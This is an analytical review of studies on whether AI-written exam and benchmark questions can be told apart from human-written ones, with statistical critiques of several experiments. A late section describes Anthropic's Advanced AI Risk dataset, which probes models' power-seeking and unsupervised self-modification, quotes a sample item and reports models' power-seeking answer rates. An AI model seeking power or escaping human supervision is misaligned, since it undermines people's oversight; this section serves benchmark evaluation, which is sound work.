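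Neither the choice of generator nor editing explains why these judges succeeded where others failed. GPT-3.5 wrote both the questions that the Vietnamese lecturers spotted easily and the ones that Bonn's students mostly couldn't identify. GPT-4o wrote questions for Saarland, where students beat chance, and for Linde and colleagues in Cologne, where neither students nor physicians did. At Saarland, experts adapted the AI questions to German guidelines and adjusted some of the wording, whereas Cheung and colleagues left ChatGPT's output unedited.

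The type of question probably matters. The Vietnamese survey included true-or-false statements and calculation exercises as well as multiple choice, and respondents as a whole did worst on multiple choice, with only about 30% correct. On two of ChatGPT's multiple-choice questions, 69% and 74% of respondents answered "human". Most of the other experiments used only multiple choice, which has a short, standard format. But lecturers who scored 13.5 out of 15 in the Vietnamese survey must have done well on every type of question. Knowledge of the subject may matter too. Vu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's Vietnamese finance terms were slightly wrong for academic use, which a lecturer is more likely to see than a student. But the EC-TEL instructors also knew their subjects.

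What fits best, I think it fair to say, is familiarity with the human-written questions.

Some people may identify AI-written questions only because they remember the human-written ones and can label everything else "AI", without noticing anything about the questions themselves. The lecturers presumably knew their academy's workbook. German medical students practise on old licensing questions, which Vogt and colleagues mention as a possible influence on their result. In Cologne, by contrast, every question was new, and Alnomasy's educators came from many countries and were unlikely to have seen one another's questions. No experiment has varied familiarity while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

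### When the judges also sit the test

The Bonn students answered the 2023 questions in addition to guessing who wrote them. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 the topic and learning objective of each of the lecturer's questions, and they dropped four of GPT-3.5's 25 questions from the analysis because some of the answer options were wrong. Students got 62% of the lecturer's questions right and 69% of GPT-3.5's, a difference that was not significant. But the lecturer's questions were better at separating strong students from weak ones, with an average discrimination of 0.36 compared with 0.24 for GPT-3.5's, some of which hardly separated them.

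Linde and colleagues used a similar design with a newer generator and registered their hypotheses in advance. Specialists wrote 24 questions on radiology, nuclear medicine and radiation oncology, and GPT-4o wrote one on each of the same topics. In a mock exam, 82 students and 46 physicians answered all 48 questions and could guess whether a human or AI wrote each one. Their guesses were right 49% of the time. They answered 65% of the human-written questions and 67% of GPT-4o's correctly. Average discrimination was 0.27 for the human-written questions and 0.29 for GPT-4o's.

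This is the best evidence so far that a set of model-written exam questions can pass on both counts. With the 48 questions treated as the sample, the 90% interval for guessing accuracy is about 46% to 52%. That is within five points of 50%, although Linde and colleagues didn't set a margin beforehand.

Accuracy varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If 100 people had guessed independently on each question, the standard deviation would have been about 5 points. So some questions probably seemed machine-written to most people and others seemed human-written, but these shared impressions were wrong as often as they were right.

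The comparison of difficulty is imprecise because it covers only 24 questions by GPT-4o and 24 by humans, and adding another thousand students would barely help. The 95% interval runs from GPT-4o's questions being about 10 points harder to about 15 points easier. Linde and colleagues planned for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but they calculated this from the number of participants. With 24 questions in each set, the chance is closer to 40%.

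Matching the topics also made the two sets more alike in a way that has little to do with quality. In one pair of questions about follow-up after radiotherapy, both correct answers mention detecting recurrent tumours early and managing side effects, so a participant who worked out one answer had a strong hint for the other.

Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025), in *LLMs in the Classroom*, found that students scored lower on ChatGPT's questions than on their instructor's, although they rated the two about equally likely to be human-written. The instructor of an operating systems course wrote 32 quiz and exam questions, and ChatGPT-4o produced acceptable counterparts for 24 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each student one version of each of these 24 questions. Students also rated the probability that a human alone had written the question, on a six-point scale from 0% to 100% that left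 out 50%. The average rating was 0.62 for the instructor's questions and 0.60 for ChatGPT's, which was not a significant difference. Students scored significantly higher on the instructor's questions (0.83) than on ChatGPT's (0.74).

The gap in scores is less solid than random assignment makes it sound. The instructor's average includes the eight questions that had no counterpart, and these supplied about 40% of the responses to human-written questions. If those eight were easy, they could produce much of the gap by themselves. The significance test also treats 714 responses from 23 students as if they were independent. Witsken and colleagues suggest that students may have been used to the instructor's approach. If so, this familiarity helped them answer the questions but not recognise who wrote them, which counts somewhat against the conjecture about familiarity above. (They knew the instructor's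 style, though, and not the questions themselves.)

The Bonn group found a much larger gap in students' scores when it returned to neurophysiology with GPT-4o. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) tested 145 students on 20 questions by a lecturer and 20 by the model. The students answered 77% of GPT-4o's questions correctly and only 48% of the lecturer's. The researchers also labelled each question with its supposed author, making half the labels false, and asked students to rate the wording. Students gave lower ratings to questions labelled as ChatGPT's, whoever had written them, and a question's true origin made no significant difference to its ratings.

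The students weren't asked to guess who wrote each question, so we don't know whether they would have noticed which ones GPT-4o wrote. The two sets seemed equally well worded to them but differed by 29 points in difficulty. Laupichler and colleagues think a broad list of topics led GPT-4o to write general questions about one topic each, while the lecturer's questions combined several.

The table puts the studies side by side. An asterisk marks a significant difference, and the Saarland scores are medians across questions.

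| Study | Generator | Judgment of origin or wording | Score, human / model | Discrimination, human / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laupichler and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 57% of guesses correct* | 62% / 69% | 0.36 / 0.24* |
| Linde and colleagues | GPT-4o | 49% of guesses correct | 65% / 67% | 0.27 / 0.29 |
| Witsken and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | Rated 62% / 60% likely to be human | 83% / 74%* | Not reported |
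| Vogt and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.9% of guesses correct* | 93% / 76% | Not reported |
| Laupichler and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | Wording rated alike | 48% / 77%* | 0.30 / 0.29 |

How well people can tell the questions apart doesn't predict how much students' scores differ, or in which direction. Model-written questions were easier in Bonn and harder in the operating systems course. They may also have been harder at Saarland, where Gemini's questions taken alone were significantly harder than the licensing exam's. A benchmark builder therefore can't adjust scores for who or what wrote the questions by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

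Discrimination is just as uneven in studies that only had students take the test. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 students took an exam on which average discrimination was 0.19 for the AI-generated questions and 0.29 for the human-written ones. The study's threshold for an acceptable item was 0.20, and 56% of the AI questions fell below it, compared with 26% of the human ones. Three AI questions had negative values, meaning weaker students did better on them than stronger students. *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* reports a smaller gap, 0.24 for AI questions and 0.28 for human ones, which was not significant.

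Pooling such studies has so far been inconclusive. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a systematic review, found only two studies it could combine to compare how well ChatGPT 3.5's questions and human ones discriminate. The pooled difference was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.20. If human questions average about 0.3, the lower end would mean that ChatGPT's don't discriminate at all.

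### Comparing different exams taken by different students

The studies above gave both kinds of question to the same group of students. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) covered 91 American college classes in many subjects, so no single exam would suit them all. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare, because a class that gets 60% right may have had easy questions or strong students.

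Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the students and the properties of the questions together. The version that Isley and colleagues used gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The question's difficulty, β, is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of getting it right. A higher β means a harder question, whereas difficulty measured as the share of correct answers is higher for easier questions. The question's discrimination, α, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around β.

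All the students took the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester, which put them on one scale even though their later exams differed. Near the end of the semester, 1,208 students in 71 classes took ten-question exams that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from their course materials. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes took questions from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a standardized course for American high-school students. Neither students nor instructors knew which kind of exam they had, and nobody guessed.

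The AI questions had an average β of −0.45 and an average α of 1.3. The AP questions averaged 0.35 and 1.2. With these averages, the formula gives a student of average ability a 64% chance of answering a typical AI question correctly and a 40% chance for a typical AP question. For a student one standard deviation above average, the chances are 87% and 69%. The AI questions were clearly easier, but the difference in discrimination (α) could easily be due to chance.

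Isley and colleagues conclude that the AI questions performed comparably to expert ones. Their comparison has several weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. They didn't assign exams at random, and apart from the shared pre-test, the human-written questions came only from statistics. o3-mini wrote its questions for each course, whereas the experts had written theirs years earlier for high-school students. o3-mini also chose which of the experts' questions each class got. The analysis also assumes that students' ability stayed constant over the semester. If the classes with AI exams learned more than the statistics classes, the AI questions would look easier than they were.

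The finding that none of the AI questions had low discrimination, compared with 8% of the AP ones, has another problem. Only about 17 students answered each AI question, while about 200 answered each AP question. When the statistical model has little data on a question, it pulls that question's estimate towards the average for all questions. This is sensible for estimating ability, but it makes bad questions look more ordinary, much more so in the AI set.

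### Screening before the exam

Instructors don't want to put a broken question in front of students, so in most of these experiments someone checked the generator's questions first.

In the operating systems course, the instructor rejected most of ChatGPT's questions. The instructor first checked that each question was clear, gave no unintended clues and tested the same thing as the human-written original, then worked out the answer by hand to confirm that the correct option was there, the wrong ones were plausible and the question took about as much effort as the original. One rejected question was about how many disk operations it takes to find a file, but it left out assumptions needed to count them, so several answers were defensible. After each rejection, the researchers entered the same prompt in a new conversation. For five of the instructor's questions, many attempts produced nothing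 acceptable.

Screening of this kind affects what the experiments measure. Removing muddled questions also removes clues to their origin, and requiring similar effort makes similar scores more likely. At Cologne, the prompt asked for the same level of difficulty as the specialist's question, GPT-4o supplied two candidates per topic, and experts rejected any that were clearly too easy or too specialised. The scores were two points apart. At Bonn in 2026, a neurophysiologist checked only that GPT-4o's questions were accurate, and the scores were 29 points apart. The studies also used different prompts and subjects, so the contrast can't be attributed to screening alone. But they used the same generator and both tested German medical students, which suggests that GPT-4o's questions have no characteristic level of difficulty.

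It is unclear how much the Cologne experts changed the questions. The paper's methods section describes removing one filler word, but its discussion mentions removing or editing questions with factual errors. At Saarland, the experts accepted 36 of 44 generated questions, some after small edits, and 30 went into the exam.

This matters for benchmarks because an instructor can work through 24 questions by hand but not 48,000. Builders of large benchmarks mostly rely on models to screen questions, as Isley and colleagues did. Isley's group had o3-mini choose the ten hardest of at least twenty questions for each class, and the exams still came out easier than AP Statistics. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) adds evidence from real classes that models are poor at judging difficulty. It audited 378 generated questions, 311 of which were given to students,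 and collected 7,888 responses. The model's difficulty labels depended on the question's format and on the kind of thinking, such as recall or analysis, that the model had assigned to it.

### From students to AI models

AI models might score differently on model-written and human-written questions even if the two sets matched on everything these studies measure, including how difficult students find them and how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Both properties depend on who takes the test as well as on the questions.

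Students and language models can get questions wrong for different reasons. For example, students might average 60% on two sets of ten questions, one written by humans and one by a model. They miss four of the human-written questions because these require combining several facts, and four of the model-written ones because each depends on an obscure fact. A language model that has memorised the textbook but reasons badly would score 60% on the human-written set and 100% on the model-written set. There was a somewhat similar difference in Bonn, where the lecturer's questions combined topics and GPT-4o's tended not to.

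The wording may also help a model more than a student. Witsken and colleagues used software to compare their questions with the course textbook, and ChatGPT's were closer to it than the instructor's. They think the book was probably in ChatGPT's training data. The similarity wouldn't help students who haven't done the reading, but another model trained on the same book may answer such questions easily.

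Even a model that behaved exactly like a very good student could expose a difference that ordinary students don't. In item response theory, a question provides information equal to α²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Adding this up over all the questions gives the test's information, I, and its reliability at that level of ability is I / (1 + I). Take ten questions with the average values from the AI exams and ten with those from AP Statistics:

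| Test-taker's ability | Reliability, ten typical AI questions | Reliability, ten typical AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average student (θ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Three standard deviations above average (θ = 3) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For average students, the two tests are almost equally reliable. For much stronger test-takers, neither is very reliable, but the AI test is worse because its questions are easier and nearly everyone at that level gets them all right. A benchmark builder who checked the questions only on students could easily miss this. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that a model can be placed on the students' scale, which isn't true of a model that solves the hardest questions but misses some of the easiest.

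## Pooling many judgments: the game-theory experiment

Most of the experiments so far measure how often a typical judge is right. But a cue too faint for any one judge to use can still show up when thousands of judgments are pooled. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, looked for such a cue in university problems on game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do. They concluded that problems by OpenAI's GPT-5 were "indistinguishable to any single evaluator yet different in aggregate".

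The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half is probably true too, but the pooled judgments are poor evidence for it.

### The problems and the judges

Golub and colleagues asked instructors of advanced undergraduate courses for their problem sets and exams. They received about 150 problems from Berkeley, Columbia, Harvard, Penn and Yale, written over the past decade, and dropped a few that fell outside the usual syllabus.

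GPT-5 wrote more than 100 problems from each of two prompts, using little reasoning for the short prompt and a high reasoning setting for the long one. The short prompt resembles what a busy instructor might type. It gives GPT-5 the role of a professor at a top department, lists the topics and calls for original questions. The long prompt has 277 lines and specifies 100 to 150 words per question, no hints, and later parts that would challenge a strong student. It also states that another language model will try to spot GPT-5's questions, and includes that model's instructions.

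In one long-prompt problem, two towns each set a toll between 0 and 1, and traffic equals 1 minus the sum of the tolls. Each town wants to maximize its own revenue. Students must find the tolls that neither town would want to change on its own, which are 1/3 each (or 1 each, which leaves no traffic to charge). They then compare the total toll from the first solution, 2/3, with the total that would maximize the towns' combined revenue, 1/2.

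Golub and colleagues wanted judges to respond to a problem's content, not its style, so they had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrite every problem, including the professors'. Gemini reduced each problem to a short summary of its game theory, then used the summary to write a new word problem. The original solution still had to solve the new problem. Gemini also wrote all the solutions that judges saw. The researchers checked ten of these by hand and found them correct.

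They then picked 90 problems at random from each of the three sets: professors', short-prompt and long-prompt. The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory, all at Northwestern University. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of three conditions:

- 25 judges saw the professors' problems and the long-prompt problems, with solutions.
- 19 judges saw the professors' problems and the short-prompt problems, with solutions.
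- 23 judges saw the professors' problems and the long-prompt problems, without solutions.

Each judge classified 40 problems drawn from the 180 in their condition. For each problem, judges made a forced choice and rated their confidence in it as low, medium or high. They earned $0.50 per correct answer on top of a base payment of $10 or $20.

### How the randomization test works

Golub and colleagues analysed the pooled answers with a randomization test, which asks how well the same answers would have matched the problems' labels if those labels were arbitrary. It has four steps:

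1. Count the share of all judgments that are correct.
2. Keep every answer as it is, but relabel the problems at random, with half called "human" and half "model". This is a balanced labelling.
3. Count the share of judgments that would be correct under the new labels.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of labellings, counting the true one, that do at least as well as the true one.

Suppose three judges classify four problems. Professors wrote problems 1 and 2, and a model wrote 3 and 4. All three judges call problem 1 human, two call problem 2 human, and one each calls problems 3 and 4 human. There are six ways to label two of the four problems "human":

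| Problems labelled "human" | Correct judgments out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the truth) | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 |

Only the true labelling reaches 9, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the lowest p-value four problems can give, however good the judges are. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) traces the method to an experiment the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935, in which a colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. With eight cups, four of each kind, there are 70 labellings, so a perfect score gives a p-value of 1/70.

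The 180 problems have about 10⁵³ balanced labellings, so Golub and colleagues drew 10,000 at random. If 139 of those do at least as well as the true labelling, the p-value is (139 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or 0.014. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives this formula, which adds one to the numerator and denominator.

The method still works when judgments of the same problem aren't independent. If ten judges give the same answer for the same reason, a random relabelling makes all ten right or all ten wrong together, just as the true label does. The method also works when judges lean towards one answer. In the toy case, seven of the 12 answers are "human", yet the six labellings average exactly 6 correct out of 12, because each problem is labelled "human" in three of the six.

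All this depends on the condition that, if the two kinds of problem are alike, shuffling the labels leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Ritzwoller and colleagues call this the randomization hypothesis.

### What individual judges could do

Judges were right 50.9% of the time on average. The best got 70% and the worst 30%, close to the range expected from guessing. If 67 people guessed on 40 problems each, the top score would average about 68% and the bottom score about 32%. Golub and colleagues ran a randomization test for each judge, and three of the 67 had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. PhD students did no better than undergraduates, and people who expected to do well did not do significantly better than the rest.

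Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points, so the 90% interval for the average runs from about 49% to 53%. This interval is well within five points of 50%, the margin used as an example earlier, so the result is stronger evidence than a failure to beat chance.

Judges called 55.0% of GPT-5's problems and 56.9% of the professors' problems human. Golub and colleagues describe mistaking GPT-5's problems for human ones as the main error, but judges leaned towards "human" whoever had written the problem. The useful part of their answers is the gap of about two points between the two figures.

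Half the judgments took 30 seconds or less. The problems average 149 to 188 words, depending on their source, and the solutions about 300, so many judges who saw solutions must have skimmed them. A professor who worked through each problem might notice more.

### Why two weak results became a strong one

Using all 2,680 judgments, Golub and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of problem are alike (p = 0.014). Combining the two conditions with solutions gave p = 0.002, although neither was significant alone (p = 0.105 for the long prompt and 0.488 for the short one).

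Pooling can turn weak results into a strong one. If every judge had a true accuracy of 53%, one judge with 40 problems would have about a 9% chance of a significant result, and pooling 2,680 judgments would raise that to about 93%. Pooling works by shrinking the margin of error, but it doesn't shrink it enough in the two conditions with solutions. Their combined accuracy over 1,760 judgments is 51.2%, which is one standard error (about 1.2 points) above chance and would normally give a p-value of about 0.16.

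The shuffled labels probably explain this. Golub and colleagues report that the shuffled labellings of all 2,680 judgments averaged 48.8% correct. Balanced labellings can't produce that figure, because their expected average is 50% whatever the judges answered, as in the toy case, and the average over 10,000 draws would barely differ from that.

The shuffles' reported average accuracy of 0.488 may reflect unequal numbers of human-written and model-written items. An appendix gives the total as 450 problems, although the researchers selected only 270. The total would be 450 if the analysis counted the same problem with and without its solution as two items, but counted the professors' problems with solutions only once for the two conditions that shared them. That would give 180 human-written items and 270 model-written ones. If the shuffles kept those totals, each item had a 40% chance of being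 labeled "human". Judges answered "human" about 56% of the time, so the expected accuracy would be 0.56 × 0.40 + 0.44 × 0.60 = 0.488.

A smaller example shows why this matters. Two groups of judges share one human-written problem, and each group also sees one model-written problem that the other doesn't. Every judge answers "human" to everything, so about half their judgments are right, the ones on the shared problem. If the "human" label moves to either of the other problems, accuracy falls to about a quarter, because only half as many judges saw that problem. The true labelling scores higher than both alternatives even though the judges noticed no difference between the problems.

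The table compares the reported p-values with approximate ones from an ordinary calculation in which chance is 50%. "Confident" means the judge reported medium or high confidence.

| Judgments | Number | Correct | Reported p | Approximate p, chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, solutions shown | 1,000 | 51.9% | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| Short prompt, solutions shown | 760 | 50.3% | 0.488 | 0.43 |
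| Long prompt, no solutions | 920 | 50.3% | 0.404 | 0.43 |
| Both long-prompt conditions | 1,920 | 51.1% | 0.140 | 0.17 |
| Both conditions with solutions | 1,760 | 51.2% | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| All three conditions | 2,680 | 50.9% | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| Confident, both conditions with solutions | 920 | 53.4% | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| Confident, all three conditions | 1,478 | 52.1% | 0.057 | 0.05 |

The two columns roughly agree except in three rows, which are the three significant results. All three combine the short-prompt and long-prompt conditions, where the professors' problems would have counted once even though two groups judged them. Combining the two long-prompt conditions keeps the labels balanced, and the reported value for that combination is not significant.

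The last row doesn't fit, because it also combines the two prompts but has the p-value that balanced labels would give. Perhaps the researchers ran some of the tests differently. That might also explain why they give two p-values for confident judgments with solutions, 0.0006 in the abstract (including the version on Siniscalchi's website) and results, and 0.012 in the conclusion. The second is much closer to the 0.02 in the table. Only the code could show what happened, but the average of 48.8% shows that the test of all 2,680 judgments did not use the balanced labels that the paper describes.

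A randomization test can give a very different p-value if it shuffles something that wasn't randomized. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reanalysed a trial in which six Australian hospital wards lost their weekend health services in a random order. In a simple comparison of how long patients stayed, shuffling that order gave a p-value of 0.083. Shuffling the patients' wards or months of admission, which the trial had not randomized, gave 0.0000.

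### Whether the signal is in the solutions

Golub and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of problem differ in what their solutions require, and that the problem statements contain no clues to which kind a problem is. They base this on finding significant results when judges saw solutions and none when they didn't.

A significant result and a nonsignificant one need not differ significantly. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, points out that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 are compatible with two identical experiments, because the difference between the two estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error. The right test compares the two groups directly. Judges were right 51.2% of the time with solutions and 50.3% without, a gap of 0.9 points with a standard error of about 2. Golub and colleagues' regression also found almost no effect from hiding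 the solutions (p = 0.95).

They argue that sample size can't explain the contrast, since they found nothing in a larger sample based on problem statements alone. But that sample of 1,920 judgments combines both long-prompt conditions, and the judge saw a solution in 1,000 of those judgments, leaving only 920 based on the statement alone.

Their other argument is better. Among judges who saw solutions, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.4% when low-confidence answers were dropped, as we would expect if judges sometimes notice a real cue and know they have. This implies that the low-confidence answers were about 48.8% correct, a gap of 4.6 points that falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Among judges who did not see solutions, confident answers were correct exactly half the time.

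The 53.4% is less convincing if the researchers could have reported many other results. Their two tables of pooled tests contain 12 p-values, for different combinations of prompt, solutions and confidence. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The value of 0.0006 would become 0.007, still below the usual 0.05 threshold, but 0.012 would become 0.14 and 0.02 would become 0.24. This correction is too strict here because the tests share much of their data. But Golub and colleagues name the long prompt with solutions as their primary condition, and that condition alone gave a p-value of 0.105, or 0.072 for confident answers, both above the threshold even without correction.

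The result for confident judgments is therefore promising, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment. If the true accuracy of such judgments is 53.4%, about 1,340 of them would give an 80% chance of a significant result. If judges are confident as often as they were here, collecting that many would take about 64 judges who all see solutions, compared with the 44 who did in this experiment.

### Nine features and a classifier

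A method that uses no judges gives better evidence that the two sets differ. Golub and colleagues measured nine features of each problem, including word count, the number of equations and sub-parts, and the ratio of words in the solution to words in the problem. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights the features to estimate the probability that a human wrote the problem. To test the regression, they split the problems into five groups, fitted it on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group.

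The classifier was right on 70.0% of problems when distinguishing professors' problems from those written with the long prompt, and on 66.7% when distinguishing them from those written with the short prompt. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) explain in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that this tests whether two sets differ, because if both came from the same distribution, no classifier would average above 50% on new examples. Guessing would get 120 or more out of 180 right (66.7%) only about once in 200,000 attempts. That figure is approximate because the five rounds share training data, but the result is too strong for this to matter much.

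So counting words and equations separated problems that 67 economics students could not tell apart. The judges also more often mistook the model's problems for human ones, while the classifier more often made the opposite error. Golub and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges weren't simply making noisy estimates of the same features. It may not be, because a judge who perceived exactly what the classifier measures, but needed more evidence before answering "model", would also mostly mistake the model's problems for human ones.

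The most consistent cue was the ratio of solution words to problem words, which averaged 2.27 for professors' problems, 1.96 for the short prompt and 1.66 for the long one. In Golub and colleagues' interpretation, professors write problems that call for more reasoning per word of setup. The averages suggest something plainer:

| | Professors | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the problem | 149 | 165 | 188 |
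| Words in the solution | 293 | 312 | 299 |

The solutions are about equally long, though the professors' are slightly shorter than the others. The length of the problem differs most, and judges could see that without any solution.

The regression supports the same conclusion. Golub and colleagues report that raising the ratio by one multiplies the odds of human authorship by four to six if the other features stay fixed. But those features include both word counts, which determine the ratio, so it can't change while they stay fixed. For example, a 150-word problem with a 300-word solution has a ratio of 2. Under their coefficients for both prompts together, lengthening the solution to 450 words raises the ratio to 3 but hardly changes the odds, because the penalty for a longer solution cancels the gain. Cutting the problem to 100 words also raises the ratio to 3, and it roughly triples the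 odds. For a problem of typical length, then, shortening the setup raises the odds of human authorship much more than lengthening the solution does.

The researchers designed the long prompt as their best attempt to evade detection, but it produced the longest problems and the lowest ratio. They think GPT-5 may have over-interpreted the prompt's detailed instructions. They also warn against reading too much into the classifier, because it learned patterns in the problems from two particular prompts, and a different prompt could probably remove those patterns.

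Golub and colleagues caution that different doesn't mean worse. They chose not to rate the problems' quality, and a longer setup could be padding or a helpful explanation. They worry that an instructor could check each problem, find nothing wrong and still give students a different mix of problems from what professors would have written. A benchmark builder who approves items one at a time runs the same risk. Neither the judges nor the classifier measured whether the mix affects scores.

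### What the rewriting removes and what it may add

Rewriting every problem in one voice removes most of the clues that helped the experienced annotators in Russell and colleagues' study, such as favourite words and formulaic phrasing. It also removes a professor's jokes, odd notation and references to last week's lecture. It may also fix ambiguous wording, since Gemini had to produce a problem that the existing solution would solve. This design is sensible for a study of content, and Golub and colleagues state that their hypothesis concerns the rewritten problems.

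Because Gemini had reworded every problem, the judges chose between a professor's idea and one of GPT-5's without seeing the original wording of either. The results therefore can't show whether the same judges would have recognised GPT-5's original text. Benchmark builders also don't normally have a language model reword their human-written items.

The rewriting may also have created some of the difference that the classifier found. The long prompt specified 100 to 150 words, but the rewritten problems average 188. Either GPT-5 exceeded the limit or Gemini added words, and Gemini may have added more to some kinds of problem than to others. For example, a plain mathematical setup might need more added story than a problem that already had one. Since the classifier's main cue depends on the length of the rewritten text, comparing word counts before and after rewriting would show how much of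 that cue came from Gemini.

A fourth group of judges could have classified the original, unedited problems. If they had done well, they would have provided the positive control that the experiment lacks, and the difference between their accuracy and the other groups' would have measured how much the original style helped judges tell model-written problems from human-written ones.

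## Differences that software finds and readers miss

Golub and colleagues' classifier detected a difference that their judges missed, but nobody measured whether the difference affected scores. Measuring that requires a set of questions on the same subjects, some written by people and some by a model, that other models have answered. Anthropic published such a set in 2022.

### The Advanced AI Risk questions

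Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including desire for power, desire for wealth and willingness to cooperate with copies of oneself. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. An internal 2022 version of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the rest, and crowd workers spot-checked them. The questions are about the inclinations of the model being tested. One is whether the model expects to become advanced enough to check its own code unsupervised, and the power-seeking answer is that it would like to start today rather than keep human input. The score for a category is the percentage of answers that match the risky behaviour.

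Researchers who reanalysed the set in 2024 read randomly chosen questions and found it hard to tell which ones a person had written. This was an impression, as they didn't count right and wrong guesses. A simple classifier, by contrast, separated the model-written power-seeking questions from the human-written ones with 99% accuracy.

The classifier used sentence embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, here 1,024 of them, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one that rose with formality and one that rose with how realistic the setting was. Each question could then be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. The two groups of questions are linearly separable if a straight line can put all the human-written dots on one side and all the model-written dots on the other. Otherwise, the linear accuracy is the share of dots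 that the best line puts on the correct side.

With more numbers per question, the line becomes a flat surface, and separating the dots becomes too easy. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat surface can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 questions, even with random labels. The researchers appear to have avoided this problem by compressing each list to two numbers before measuring separability.

It is less clear what the classifier picked up. The researchers had a language model compare samples, and the comparison suggested differences in formality, readability, realism and topic. The layout also differed. Every human-written question, and no model-written one, ended with "Answer:". Human-written questions had up to eight options, while model-written ones always had two. If the researchers left these features in the text they embedded, the 99% may partly reflect layout, which readers thinking about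 meaning can easily ignore.

Scores also differed between the two sets. Averaged over the categories, GPT-3.5's scores on human-written and model-written questions were 14 percentage points apart, and Claude 3 Haiku's were 23 points apart. With around 500 human-written and 1,000 model-written questions per category, chance differences in which questions got written would produce a gap of only about two points. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so the two sets would lead to opposite conclusions about whether it usually turns power down.

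That extreme case may be partly due to an error in the answer key. The researchers list power-seeking among the categories where they found the entire key inverted. If the 88% comes from an inverted key, the correct figure is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13 and reverses. It is unclear whether they fixed the key before scoring. Either way, reading the questions one by one had not revealed how differently models would score on them.

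The researchers then had newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write replacement questions. They supplied better examples, asked for variety and had a judge model discard weak questions. The gaps in scores fell to two or three points, roughly what chance alone would produce, and a linear classifier's accuracy on the power-seeking questions fell to 70%. Even 70% may overstate the remaining difference, because if model-written questions outnumber human-written ones two to one, as they did in the original set, a classifier that always answers "model" scores 67%.

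However, the better generator closed the gap only after the researchers had used software to extract recurring topics from the human-written questions, such as supervision, the appeal of power and the US presidency, and had told the generator to write about them. This shows that a model can match a human-written set when someone tells it what the set is about, but it might not if it chooses its own topics.

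The researchers dropped the topic instructions from their final version, so the questions they recommend are not the ones that matched the human-written set. They doubted that the human-written questions covered every topic of interest, and those questions had faults of their own. On a ten-point scale, a judge model gave the human-written questions an average of 7.2 and the original model-written ones 8.1. A model's rating of model-written text is weak evidence, even when the two models come from different companies. But the researchers are right not to treat the human-written set as the standard. When two sets meant to measure the same inclination disagree by 23 points, at least one is wrong, and it could be the human-written one.

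### What models ask about

The model that wrote those questions is long obsolete, so its questions may not be typical. *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied four later models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each wrote 1,024 questions about the same 256 Wikipedia passages, with a one-line instruction to make them self-contained. The paper compared these with questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote for TriviaQA and questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia passages for HotpotQA.

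| | Two human-written sets | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that ask for a description | 1.5–3.0% | 27.1–44.7% |
| Questions about who someone is or who did something | 34.2–39.7% | 9.3–14.8% |
| Questions that ask for a specific fact or figure | 9.5–10.5% | 18.3–30.5% |
| Average length in words | 14.0–18.0 | 15.3–23.6 |
| Standard deviation of length | 6.5–10.0 | 3.6–5.6 |
| Average words needed for an answer | 2.0–2.2 | 7.3–13.7 |

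The crowd workers also drew mostly on the beginning of a passage, while the models used all parts of it fairly evenly.

Two sets of questions can differ in length even when no single question looks out of place. HotpotQA's questions average 18.0 words and GPT-4o's 16.7, so a 17-word question could easily come from either. But GPT-4o's lengths vary much less. If lengths followed a bell curve, about one in nine HotpotQA questions would have 30 words or more, compared with about one in 2,000 of GPT-4o's. Someone who reads questions one at a time can't notice that long ones are so rare.

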